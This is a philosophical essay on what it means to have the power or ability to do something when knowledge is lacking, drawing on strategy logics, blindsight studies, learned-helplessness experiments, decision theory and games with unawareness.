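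Without the assumption, ◇K[i stit]φ can give the wrong result. Suppose the window is unlocked and opening it counts as a single action. On the history where she opens it, she knows she is opening it, so ◇K[i stit]φ is true. But beforehand she doesn't know that she can, so K◇[i stit]φ is false. It would be strange to say that she has the epistemic ability to open a window she thinks may be locked. Duijf and colleagues leave open whether their formula is right for such cases.

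### Plans that the agent can carry out

Opening a phone takes one decision, but many goals take several, and an agent may learn something between decisions. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, deals with whole strategies, which are plans that assign an action to every state the agent might be in. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that a group A, possibly of one agent, has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does.

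The original logic assumes that agents always know the current state, and adding a symbol for knowledge doesn't solve the problem by itself. Jamroga and Ågotnes show why in *Constructive Knowledge* with the example of a banker and a robber. The banker sets the code of a safe, and the robber, who doesn't know the code, gets locked in the vault if he types the wrong one. Yet there is a function from states to actions that always opens the safe, because it assigns to each state the action of typing the code set in that state. Any such function counts as a strategy in the first logics that combined ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with knowledge. So in those logics the robber has a strategy for opening the safe, and even knows that he has one.

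The robber can't follow the plan with a separate line for each code, because he would have to act differently in situations that look the same to him. Most logicians therefore rule out such plans by requiring a strategy to be uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. "Type 23087, whatever the code is" is uniform, although it works only if the code is 23087.

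Uniformity is not enough either. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and left, and the robber is standing in front of the safe. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy that would open it. The robber knows that some such strategy would work, but he doesn't know which one, so he is in the same position as Ruth.

Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that before the banker chooses a code, the robber has no uniform strategy for opening the safe, because he would have to type the same number whichever code the banker chose. Once the banker has chosen, the robber "magically" gets a uniform strategy, even though he has learned nothing. This is a good reason not to equate having a uniform strategy with being able to rob the bank at will.

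Following earlier work by Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek, they distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones below it:

1. The agent has a uniform strategy that works and knows which it is. The phone's owner is at this level.
2. The agent knows that some uniform strategy works, but not which. Ruth is here, and so is the robber once the banker has gone to lunch.
3. The agent has a uniform strategy that works but may not know that there is one. Dotty, who wrongly believes that her door is locked, is here.
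4. The agent might happen to act in a way that brings the result about, though no uniform strategy describes it. The robber is here before the banker sets the code.

The two lowest levels coincide when the goal takes only one action, because doing the same thing in every situation is a uniform plan.

Philosophers would call level 1 knowledge *de re*, because it is knowledge of a particular strategy, and level 2 knowledge *de dicto*, because it is only knowledge that there is one. Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, expresses the difference with formulas that refer to strategies directly. In his example, player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and player B then wins by choosing the other number. "B knows that there is a strategy with which B wins" is true, but "there is a strategy that B knows to be a winning one" is false. As with the cards, only the order of "knows"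 and "there is" has changed. Player A knows which choice would make B win, so someone may know which action works even when the person who has to act does not.

Jamroga and Ågotnes capture level 1 by adding constructive knowledge to the logic. They borrow the idea from constructive mathematics, where proving that an object exists requires saying how to construct one. In their logic, an agent has constructive knowledge that she can achieve something only if a single strategy works from every state she can't rule out. It isn't enough for each state to have some strategy that works there.

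### Which ignorance matters

On this account, an agent can know how to achieve a goal without knowing exactly what situation she is in. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao 2017) describes a traveller at a fork in the road. One road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and she can't tell which is which. She has a winning choice and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know how to reach prosperity. Now suppose that she doesn't know which of two forks she has come to, but the left road leads to prosperity at both. She knows how to reach prosperity, because going left works at either fork.

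Whether an agent knows her winning action can also depend on memory. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, the agent chooses which of two states comes next, and then can't tell which one she is in. She would know what to do if she remembered her choice, but they assume that she doesn't. So she knows how to reach a state in which she has a winning action, but not how to reach one in which she knows what that action is. Someone who sets a new code on his phone and then forgets it is in the same position.

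An agent can also have a winning action without knowing that she has one. Suppose a proposal passes only if both members of a committee vote for it, and one member can't tell whether passing or rejecting it would lead to the result she wants. If rejecting it would, she can secure that result alone by voting against it. But if passing it would, she needs the other member's vote. So when rejection would lead to the result she wants, she has a winning vote but doesn't know that she has one.

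All these logics treat an agent as knowing whatever follows from her information. A chess novice who can see the board would therefore count as knowing how to play any forced win, however many moves it takes.

### A navy that knows there is a safe route

Naumov and Yuan (2019), in *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, use an example from the Battle of the Atlantic. A British convoy has to take one of three routes, and a German U-boat has to pick a route on which to wait. Russian mines block route 1, but neither the British nor the Germans know this.

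Suppose British codebreakers learn that the U-boat will take route 2. The U-boat and the mines can block at most two of the three routes, so the British know that they have a winning move. That move is to take route 3, because the mines are on route 1. But for all the British know, the mines are on route 3 and route 1 is safe. No route is safe in every case they have to consider, so in Naumov and Yuan's logic they do not have the power to save the convoy.

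The British and the Russians together do have that power. The Russians presumably know where they laid their mines and can tell which route is blocked, so by pooling their information the two can work out that the convoy should take route 3. Nothing the Russians do now affects the convoy, so they contribute only knowledge, yet adding them gives the group a power that the British lack alone. If power were causal ability, the Russians would add nothing, because the British can already sail by route 3.

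Without the codebreakers, the British would lack even causal ability. Both stit theory and alternating-time logic require an action that guarantees the result whatever the other agents do, and no route is safe from a U-boat that may still go anywhere. Ignorance of the mines doesn't take away causal ability, because the mines are already in place. If the U-boat were also already in place on route 2, the British would have the causal ability to save the convoy without any intelligence, just as the robber gained causal ability by waiting, without learning anything. So ignorance of someone's choice takes away causal ability only when they haven't yet made the choice.

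### When each member holds part of the answer

The British and the Russians raise a question about groups in general. Logicians distinguish three ways in which a group can know something:

- It is *distributed* knowledge if the members would know it after pooling everything they know.
- It is *mutual* knowledge if every member knows it.
- It is *common* knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

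Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, describe two doctors treating a patient who has two illnesses. One doctor is sure only of the first illness, and the other only of the second. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other, so neither doctor knows how to cure even the illness she is sure of. Their pooled knowledge is enough to establish that the patient has both illnesses and which pair of treatments would cure them. Liu and Wang therefore say that the doctors distributedly know how to cure the patient.

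Whether the doctors have the power to cure the patient seems to depend on whether they talk. In Liu and Wang's definition, a group's strategy assigns an action to each state of the group's pooled information. If the doctors don't talk, each has to choose a treatment using only her own knowledge, so neither can follow that strategy. The definition describes what they could do after a conversation, but the conversation isn't one of the actions in the model. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015) is more explicit, since its formulas concern what a coalition can achieve "by sharing their knowledge".

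Naumov and Tao also use distributed knowledge. They defend it for cases such as a panel of experts who meet to work out a strategy, which is reasonable as long as the experts do meet. One of their examples shows what happens if they don't. Three people, whom we can call Ana, Ben and Cleo, each vote left or right, and the majority decides. Voting right would get them what they want, but only Cleo can tell, because Ana and Ben can't rule out that the answer is left.

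Any two of Ana, Ben and Cleo have enough votes to decide the matter. Ana and Ben know that they have a winning vote but not which it is. Ben and Cleo know how to win on Naumov and Tao's definition, because Cleo's information counts as theirs. But if Cleo hasn't spoken to Ben, he has no more reason to choose the winning vote than he had when paired with Ana.

Requiring every member to know the whole plan would be too strict. Suppose a safe has two dials in separate rooms, and Ruth and her brother must each set one of them at the same time without talking. If each knows the setting for their own dial, they can open the safe, although neither knows the full combination. If each knows only the setting for the other's dial, they can't. They have distributed knowledge of the combination in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. *Representing Strategies* (2016) makes the general point that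 when each member of a coalition has a uniform strategy, each has to know their own part of the plan but need not be able to identify the whole. This requires more than distributed knowledge of the plan but less than mutual knowledge of it.

In other cases, a group can fail even if everybody knows which plans work. Suppose the safe opens at 10 and 20 or at 30 and 40, and jams at any other pair. Ruth and her brother both know this, and each knows that the other does. They could still jam it if she sets her dial to 10 and he sets his to 40, because neither knows the other's strategy.

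In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) show that agents need common knowledge of one another's strategies to solve the consensus problem, in which all of them have to settle on the same one of two values. They also analyse a position in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. A player who knows her partner's strategy can learn something about the cards from his moves. In this position, the partner can make a certain move safely only if he knows that she will draw the right conclusion from it, so he has to know that she knows his strategy.

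Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single kind of collective knowledge fits every case. A gang of robbers who can discuss their plans beforehand needs only distributed knowledge, but a gang that must coordinate on the spot without talking needs something like common knowledge. The people who know that a plan is good may not even belong to the group that carries it out. For example, a company may follow a production plan that only its consultants know is good. So one of the logics Jamroga and Ågotnes discuss names two groups in each formula, those who carry out the strategy and those who can identify it.

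A group whose knowledge is only distributed among its members has the causal ability to succeed if some combination of their actions would work. Whether it can also succeed deliberately depends on whether its members can talk before they act, and how much they need to tell one another depends on the task. Even a group that shares everything may be unable to work out a plan. Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) note that no algorithm can find uniform strategies for a team in every case.

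Some groups have a different problem, which sharing knowledge can't solve. In Liu and Wang's example, two people can get a heavy couch through a narrow doorway, but one person alone lacks even the causal ability to do so, however much she knows about moving couches.

### The word "power"

These senses differ, because in some of the formalism's models an agent has a winning action without knowing that she has one, and in others she knows that she has one without knowing which it is. So "she knows there is a way" doesn't imply "she knows a way", and "she doesn't know of any action that would work" doesn't imply "no action of hers would work".

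Logicians nevertheless disagree about which sense to build their theories on. Jamroga and Ågotnes find all four of their levels useful but consider knowing which strategy works particularly important and natural. Belardinelli holds that an agent with an effective strategy should ideally know which it is. Naumov and Yuan build that requirement into their symbol for a coalition's power. These are sensible choices of definition for describing plans that an agent could deliberately carry out, but none of the theorems supports them over the alternatives.

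*A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) makes the opposite choice. It defines a coalition as unable to ensure a result if, whatever joint action the coalition takes, the other agents could respond in a way that prevents the result. The definition ignores what the coalition knows, and Wang leaves inability under imperfect information for later work. One motivation is safety, since people can trust a containment mechanism only if the system inside is unable to get around it. Ignoring knowledge makes sense for that purpose, because if being unable to open the phone only meant not knowing which code works, Ruth would count as unable to open it until she guessed the code.

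Even inability in Wang's sense doesn't guarantee that the result won't happen. Without intelligence, the British are unable to ensure that the convoy arrives, but the Germans are also unable to ensure that it doesn't. To be certain that something won't happen, we therefore need to show that somebody is able to prevent it, which takes a different formula. Which formula should define power depends on what we want to use the word for, not on the logic.

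## Does an agent have an ability that it does not believe it has?

Dotty wrongly believes that her door is locked. According to the conditional analysis, she can leave, because she would walk out if she tried. Unlike Ruth, she lacks only a reason to try.

The table applies three tests to Ruth, Dotty and the traveller who has never thought of charging his phone from the hotel television.

| Case | Would some available action work? | Would the agent succeed by trying? | Does the agent know of an action that would work? |
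|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown code (Ruth) | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
| Door thought locked (Dotty) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Option never conceived (the traveller) | Yes | Not unless the idea occurs to him | No |

All three people have causal ability and none has epistemic ability, so they differ only in the middle column. The traveller's entry in that column depends on what he sets out to do. If he set out to charge his phone, he would look for an adapter or ask at reception instead of using the socket. If he set out to use the socket, he would succeed, but he can't set out to do something he has never thought of.

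Suppose Dotty doesn't believe she can leave, and a friend calls through the door, "It's not locked, you can leave!" He seems to be telling her about an ability she already has. If ability required belief, his remark would, strangely, be false when he made it and become true only because she believed him.

An exact duplicate of Dotty in a room whose door really is locked would share all her beliefs, but only Dotty could leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which people have because of their internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Duplicates have the same narrow abilities. Dotty has a wide ability to leave that her duplicate lacks, because only Dotty's door is unlocked.

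### Guessing correctly about things one can't see

Dotty is invented, but some real people can do things they would probably say they can't. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that some of these patients can point to things in the blind area when asked to guess their location, although the patients insist they see nothing there. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this blindsight.

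*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments by Weiskrantz's team on a patient known as DB. The team first asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for it with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. When asked to choose between two possibilities, such as an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line, he scored well above chance, and he did better as the stimuli got larger.

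Outside the laboratory, DB would have had little reason to point at lights he couldn't see, but the experimenters gave him one by asking him to guess. Like Dotty, he succeeded once he tried, though not every time, and his accuracy depended on whether he looked towards the light or pointed at it.

Another patient, GY, shows that an ability of this kind can be oddly restricted. *The nature of blindsight* describes a task in which he had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" when an arrow pointed left. He performed at chance, though he did well on the ordinary version without being aware of the stimulus. Anyone who knew which way the arrow pointed could easily reverse the answer. GY's brain evidently registered the direction, but he couldn't use the information however he liked. Dotty has no such restriction. Once she learns that the door is open, she can go out, let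 someone in or prop it ajar.

Researchers disagree about whether blindsight patients have any conscious vision in their blind field. *The nature of blindsight* sets out the case for unconscious vision. Even when patients perform equally well in both halves of the visual field, they report awareness only on the sighted side. They are also more sensitive when choosing between two alternatives than when saying whether anything was there, even after correcting for the difference between the tasks. A reluctance to say "yes, I saw something" wouldn't explain this difference in sensitivity.

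Other results suggest that some patients have faint conscious vision. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, ran three experiments with a patient called GR. The first two reproduced the usual findings, but the third suggested that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016), Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi asked SL, who had a complete lesion of the left primary visual cortex, to judge the orientation, colour, contrast and motion of stimuli. They varied how she reported her experience across experiments, and the results differed between measures.

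Another worry is that people may say "I didn't see it" whenever they are unsure. Some researchers had reported producing temporary blindsight by applying magnetic pulses to the back of the head. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* tested this with a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on how ready people are to say yes. The supposedly unconscious vision turned out not to be unconscious, and equally good "evidence" for it appeared when the pulses weren't disrupting the visual cortex.

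This dispute matters a great deal for theories of consciousness but less for theories of ability. Even if GR has a faint impression that she wouldn't call seeing, she may underestimate what she can do with it. A more serious difficulty is that a patient who sincerely says "I saw nothing" isn't saying that he couldn't tell which stimulus it was. He may have no view about how well he guesses. Blindsight is therefore better evidence that people can respond to things they aren't aware of than that they can have abilities they believe they lack. It does show that an agent's own report, whether from a patient or an AI model, can be a poor guide to what the agent can do.

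### Dogs that didn't jump

An experiment with dogs seems to match Dotty more closely. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the first group lay strapped in a hammock and received 64 electric shocks, which they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group, the "yoked" dogs, received shocks of the same length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

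A day later, the first two groups went into a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. The third group had the same test. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier during those ten seconds, or end it by jumping afterwards. Each dog had ten trials, each lasting up to a minute.

| Group | Mean time to jump (seconds) | Mean failures in ten trials | Dogs that failed nine or more trials |
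|---|---|---|---|
| Could end the earlier shocks | 27.00 | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.93 | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Could not end the earlier shocks | 48.22 | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

A week later, Seligman and Maier gave those six yoked dogs ten more trials, and five failed all ten. Physical weakness doesn't seem to explain this, because yoked dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then sat through it on later trials.

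Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned in the hammock that a shock was just as likely to end whether they acted or not. On their account, an animal starts trying to escape because it expects this to help, and the yoked dogs had lost that expectation. A second experiment, with nine dogs in each group, seemed to support them. Dogs that had learned to escape in the box before receiving inescapable shocks in the hammock still escaped when they returned to the box. They also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without that earlier success.

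On this explanation, the yoked dogs are much like Dotty. The way out is open and they are physically able to take it, but they wrongly expect that nothing they do will help.

Nearly fifty years later, the same two psychologists reversed their original explanation. In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman argue that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. The passivity comes from activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem that inhibits escape. When an action ends the shock, the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and quietens the dorsal raphe nucleus.

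Much of the evidence comes from later work on rats, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) review in *From helplessness to controllability*. Rats that can't end a series of shocks show much stronger activity in this nucleus than rats that receive the same shocks but can end them by turning a wheel. Suppressing the activity during either the shocks or the later test prevents the usual effects. When experimenters use drugs to activate the serotonin neurons there, rats that have had no shocks, and so no chance to learn that nothing they do helps, behave as if they had received inescapable shocks.

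The original theory also had trouble explaining why the effect of inescapable shock typically wore off within two or three days, since a learned belief should last longer. The dogs that still failed after a week don't settle whether inescapable shock alone can have a lasting effect, because they had also failed ten trials in the box itself.

So the yoked dogs may have had no belief about whether they could escape, in which case they aren't examples of agents that wrongly believe they lack an ability. The revision also makes it less clear that they were able to escape. If activity in the brainstem kept them from starting to escape, they were more like Lehrer's man with the aversion to red sweets than like Dotty. Their occasional jumps suggest that the inhibition wasn't complete, though a dog that jumped during one shock in ten may still have been unable to jump during the other nine.

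The revised theory still includes expectations. Maier and Seligman think that experience of control can change the pathway between the two brain areas so that the animal comes to expect control. This would help explain why dogs that had escaped before kept trying.

The evidence that belief can stop an agent from using an ability is better for people. Hiroto (1974) found that telling people a task's outcome depended on chance impaired their attempts to escape from noise, much as earlier exposure to uncontrollable noise did. Such an instruction changes what people expect without changing what would happen if they acted. Hiroto speculated that both groups had come to expect their responses to make no difference.

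### Options that the agent doubts

Dotty would leave if she tried, but it doesn't follow that she ought to try. That depends partly on how confident she is that the door is locked and on what she would lose by checking. Decision theory, the usual tool for such questions, ranks a person's options by how good their outcomes are and how likely she thinks those outcomes are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, asks what should count as an option.

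Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be better than turning back or looking for an easier crossing upstream. But the water is up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts she would make it. Hedden thinks she ought not to ford the creek. He means "ought" in the subjective sense, which depends on what a person believes. If your friend has a headache and you have rat poison pills that you reasonably believe are painkillers, you subjectively ought to give your friend the pills.

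Decision theory gives the wrong answer if we simply put "ford the creek" on Jane's list. The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × U(Oᵢ)

where each Oᵢ is a possible outcome, P(Oᵢ | A) is how likely the agent thinks the outcome is given that she does A, and U(Oᵢ) is how much she values it. Suppose Jane values getting across at 10, turning back at 4 and being swept downstream at −40, and gives herself an 80% chance of making it. Since fording the creek includes getting across, she can't both ford it and be swept away. The expected utility of fording is therefore the full 10, and the danger disappears from the calculation. The expected utility of *deciding* to ford the creek is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0, which is worse than turning back.

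Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she is able to make. He defends this with three requirements. A person must be able to carry out each of her options, she must believe that she is able to, and two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He bases the third requirement on a case in which Jane and Twin Jane have the same beliefs and desires, but only Jane can cross the creek she has come to. If options were whatever a person could in fact do, Jane ought to cross her creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, though neither could tell which of them she was.

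Replacing actual abilities with believed ones doesn't help. If both women were confident that they could cross, Twin Jane would be obliged to do something impossible. If options were only what a person knows she can do, the two women would again have different options, because Jane could know that she can cross and Twin Jane couldn't. Hedden thinks that treating options as decisions avoids these problems, because what a person can decide depends on her own mind and not on the creek.

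Harry Frankfurt describes an exception, in which a demon watches someone's brain and will strike him down if he is about to make a certain decision. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to a person in that position. But then people can't tell just by examining their own minds whether rationality demands anything of them, because someone watched by a demon may have the same beliefs and desires as someone who isn't. Mullen (2018) proposes a related account, on which a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. Schwarz objects to Hedden's history, pointing out that David Lewis defined options in terms of what an agent can make true at will, never as whatever the agent is able to do.

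None of this shows that Jane's doubts take away her ability to ford the creek. If they did, Hedden's second requirement would be unnecessary, because his first would already exclude fording from her options. He needs a separate requirement about belief because people can have abilities they don't believe they have.

His account also explains how Dotty could come to use her ability. Suppose she is 95% sure that the door is locked, but trying the handle would take three seconds and staying would take up her whole afternoon. She ought to decide to try the handle. We could reasonably criticise her for sitting there all afternoon without checking, but not Jane for refusing to risk the creek.

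It is harder to say what Dotty can decide if she is certain the door is locked. Michael Bratman holds that a person can decide to do something if and only if she doesn't believe the decision would fail. On his view, Dotty can't decide to leave. But she can decide to turn the handle, perhaps to prove to someone that the door is locked, and the door would then open. Lehrer's man has no such easy way around his aversion, because he can't bring himself to reach for the sweet.

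### Moves missing from the agent's own game

The traveller can't weigh up the socket in this way, because he gives the possibility no probability at all.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before he can have beliefs about it. In the later version, which Schipper (2014) explains in *Awareness*, the model lists the statements that the agent is aware of in each situation. An agent *implicitly* knows φ, written Lφ, when φ is true in every situation he considers possible. He *explicitly* knows φ, written Kφ, exactly when he implicitly knows φ and is also aware of it, written Aφ.

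Suppose the traveller has noticed the socket, has the right cable in his bag and knows that such sockets supply current. What he knows implies that he could charge his phone from the television, so he knows this implicitly. But he has never put the facts together, so he doesn't know it explicitly. Many models would not capture this distinction, because they assume that anyone who is aware of the parts of a statement is aware of the whole, and the traveller is aware of phones, sockets and charging. Schipper admits that this assumption is open to question, since people sometimes fail to "connect various thoughts".

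Being unaware of something also differs from not believing it. In these logics, anyone aware of a statement is aware of its negation too. Dotty is aware of the possibility of leaving by the door but rejects it. The traveller is unaware of the socket, so he hasn't rejected it, and he doesn't realise that there is anything about it he doesn't know.

Game theorists represent unawareness by giving players different versions of the same game. In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (2009), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use a collection of game trees. The largest tree contains every physically possible move, and smaller ones leave some out. A player may be at a point in the largest tree but see her situation as a point in a smaller one. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), Halpern and Rêgo similarly distinguish the modeller's game, which describes what can really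 happen, from the games the players believe they are playing.

One of Halpern and Rêgo's examples has only two moves. Call the players Alice and Bob. Alice can stop the game or pass the turn to Bob. If she passes, Bob can either keep or share. The payoffs are:

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | 1 | 1 |
| Alice passes and Bob keeps | 0 | 2 |
| Alice passes and Bob shares | 2 | 3 |

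If both players know all the moves, Alice can pass, expecting Bob to share because sharing gives him 3 and keeping gives him 2. Now suppose Bob has never thought of sharing, so he thinks keeping is his only move. If Alice passes, he keeps and gets 2, unaware that he could have got 3. If Alice realises that he is unaware of sharing, she stops, and each of them gets 1.

If we deleted sharing from the rules, Bob would still keep whenever Alice passed, and Alice would still stop. So as long as Bob is unaware of the move, he plays exactly as if he didn't have it. But if Alice mentions sharing before she moves, she can then pass and get 2 in the original game, while mentioning it makes no difference in the game without the move.

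Bob can lose the benefit of a move even when he knows about it. Suppose he is aware that he can share, but Alice thinks there is a probability *p* that he isn't. If he always shares when he is aware that he can, passing is worth 2(1 − *p*) to Alice and stopping is worth 1, so she does better by stopping if *p* is more than a half. Bob then gets 1 instead of 3 because Alice thinks he probably isn't aware that he can share.

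People can also suspect that they have overlooked something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo model this with a "virtual" move, whose consequences the player can only estimate. They compare it to how a chess program looks some moves ahead and then scores the resulting position. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) likewise lets a player investigate a vague possibility without being able to predict exactly what will happen.

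### Is the power idle, or not yet the agent's?

We could say that Bob had the power to share all along but that it went unused until he thought of sharing, or that he gained the power only when he thought of it.

The best argument for the second view is that nobody can choose an option they can't conceive of. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) restricts players to actions they are aware of for this reason. Halpern and Rêgo go further and in effect treat a player as a different agent once he discovers a new move and so believes he is in a different game. He can't plan for the discovery beforehand, and once he makes it he can't change what he has already done.

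This is a sensible way to calculate what players will do, but it is less convincing as an account of power. If the traveller notices the socket on his last morning, he may say, "I could have charged my phone all week." He seems to be right, and he may well be annoyed with himself. If he lacked the power until he noticed the socket, he would be wrong, and his annoyance would be hard to explain.

An agent can also perform an action without being aware of it. Foo and Schipper imagine a fighter pilot who means to press one button but presses another, which he isn't considering, without noticing. This shows that the action was physically possible for him, but not that he had the power to perform it deliberately. The example therefore gives only weak support to the view that he had the power but wasn't using it.

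Suppose instead that the missing idea occurs to the agent and nothing else changes. The traveller would plug in his cable and succeed, which is a good reason to say that his power was idle. The case is different for a doctor in 1850 who has mould growing on his bread. We can suppose that some long series of actions in his kitchen would turn the mould into a working antibiotic, but he has never imagined that mould could treat infections. If the idea occurred to him, he still would not know how to extract or purify the drug and would almost certainly fail, so it would be very odd to say that he had an idle power to cure his patients.

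Ruth's power isn't idle in this sense either, since she could think of the right number without having any reason to try it first.

Predictions of what someone will do are often the same whether they lack a power or have it but don't use it. Alice can ignore Bob's power to share if she is sure that he won't think of it before the game ends. But if workers haven't realised that they could shut down the factory, their employer would be unwise to treat them as powerless, since a single conversation could change what they do.

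## Does power include what an agent could find out?

Workers who have never thought of shutting down the factory only need to hear the idea. Ruth needs a six-digit code to open the phone, and how much her ignorance limits her depends on how she could get it. Ten guesses give her a 1 in 100,000 chance, but if the phone allowed unlimited guesses, she would open it in about 29 days on average at five seconds per guess.

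It is hard to say when in such a search Ruth gains the power to open the phone. An hour lets her try 720 codes, giving her about one chance in 1,400. A week gives her about one chance in eight, and 58 days make success certain. The owner can judge his risk without picking a threshold. If he can erase the phone remotely within the hour, he has little to fear from her, but if he is about to spend two months at sea, he should assume she will get in.

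A little information can shorten the search greatly. The number 220348 is also a date, 22 March 1948. If Ruth suspects that the code is somebody's birthday, she has only about 36,500 codes to try, which would take her just over two days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a real search of this kind. A cryptographer who had seen an unpublished paper posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from the title but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. Someone else soon worked out the title by using AI models to guess every plausible one. This was feasible because a paper on a known subject has far fewer plausible titles than there are possible strings of letters.

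### What Ruth would have to learn

In *The Priority of the Epistemic*, Scheall and Crutchfield use the term "epistemic burden" for everything an actor doesn't yet know but would have to know to reach a goal deliberately. They distinguish this burden from the time and effort it takes to overcome it. Ruth's burden is the same six digits whether she rings the owner or tries every code, but the call takes a minute and the search could take 58 days.

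Scheall and Crutchfield argue that the "can" in "ought implies can" has to mean "deliberately can". A person deliberately can do something if she knows enough, or can learn enough, to do it without relying on luck. If "can" included what people can do with luck, almost anything might be an obligation. The principle would also be useless as a guide, because people can't tell in advance when they will be lucky. On this view, Ruth can open the phone if the owner would give her the code, but she can't if all she can do is make ten guesses.

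They also give a shorter version, in which "deliberately can" means "knows enough to", but the longer version is better. If opening the phone would prevent a tragedy and its owner were standing next to Ruth, she could hardly excuse herself by saying she didn't know the code.

Scheall and Crutchfield's account has more trouble with Dotty, who wrongly believes that her door is locked. She could learn that it is unlocked by trying the handle for three seconds, so by their definition she deliberately can leave. But they also think that, before any conscious choice, people's minds filter out courses of action that seem impossibly hard to learn. So whether leaving occurs to Dotty as an option may depend on what she thinks she could find out, while their definition depends on what she could in fact find out. If leaving never occurs to her, they can't say that she ought to leave, because they hold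 that it is false or empty to say that someone ought to do something that never appears to her as an option.

The same problem arises when people say that somebody should have known something. Scheall and Crutchfield discuss Sanford Goldberg's example of a social worker with more than 150 cases, including a foster child who dies. Goldberg thinks she should have known the child was in danger. Scheall and Crutchfield reply that this is true only if she could have found out deliberately, and she had no time to assess every child. She could have picked out the right file only by luck. Her position is much like Ruth's, since she could have looked closely at any one file, just as Ruth can try any one code, but not at all of them.

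### Finding out first and acting afterwards

In *Epistemic cans*, Kearl and Willard-Kyle treat what a person can know, but doesn't yet, as an ordinary question about ability. They apply the possibility analysis to it, so the answer depends on which facts the context holds fixed. In one of their examples, Albert is sitting in a windowless study. He can know whether it is raining if we allow him to get up and check, but not if we hold fixed that he stays in his chair.

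Mona Simion would say that Albert is only in a position to *come to* know that it is raining. Kearl and Willard-Kyle reject this distinction because they think coming to know something is one way of knowing it. They also doubt that anyone could draw the line between the two. For example, Giada has a jackdaw at the edge of her vision. To notice it, she has to pay attention, move her eyes and perhaps lean to see past a light pole. It seems arbitrary to pick one of these steps as the point where she is no longer able to know, but only able to come to know.

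This is a good argument against a sharp line between thinking and looking, but how long finding out takes still matters. In another of their examples, David speaks no Finnish and wants to know which starters a restaurant in Helsinki serves. He can find out if he has months to take evening classes, but not while the restaurant is waiting on the phone. Likewise, a first-year medical student may have the power to acquire the power to remove an appendix, but that doesn't help a patient who needs the operation tonight.

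Even if someone can find out how to do a thing, and could do it once she knew how, it doesn't follow that she can do it. Suppose a hiker who doesn't know the way out of a forest has thirty minutes of daylight left. She needs twenty minutes to go to a hut, read the map there and come back, and another twenty to walk out by the right path. She can find out the way before dark, and she could get out before dark if she already knew it, but she doesn't have time to do both.

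Finding out how to do something can also remove the opportunity to do it. A quiz contestant may ask the audience for an answer, but doing so disqualifies her from the jackpot. She can find out the answer, and she could win the jackpot if she knew it, but she can't win it by asking the audience.

A third problem is that "she can find out" is as ambiguous as "she can open the phone". Suppose the owner would tell Ruth the code if she rang him at home, but she doesn't know his number. Dialling the right digits would still reach him, so she has the causal ability to find out the code. But this ability doesn't help her open the phone, because she knows neither the phone number nor the passcode.

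The reasoning does work when the agent already knows a single plan that covers both steps and has the time and means to finish it. If the owner's home number is on the back of the phone, "ring him and type what he tells me" is such a plan. In the language of strategy logics, Ruth then has a uniform strategy and knows which one it is, even though she doesn't yet know which keys she will press. She can open the phone within five minutes, though not immediately.

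### When the answer is already public

Ruth is missing a fact that she couldn't work out just by thinking. In other cases, people have all the information they need but can't work out the answer in time. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this. To create a key, someone multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who recovered the primes could break the encryption. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the public number is enough to determine them.

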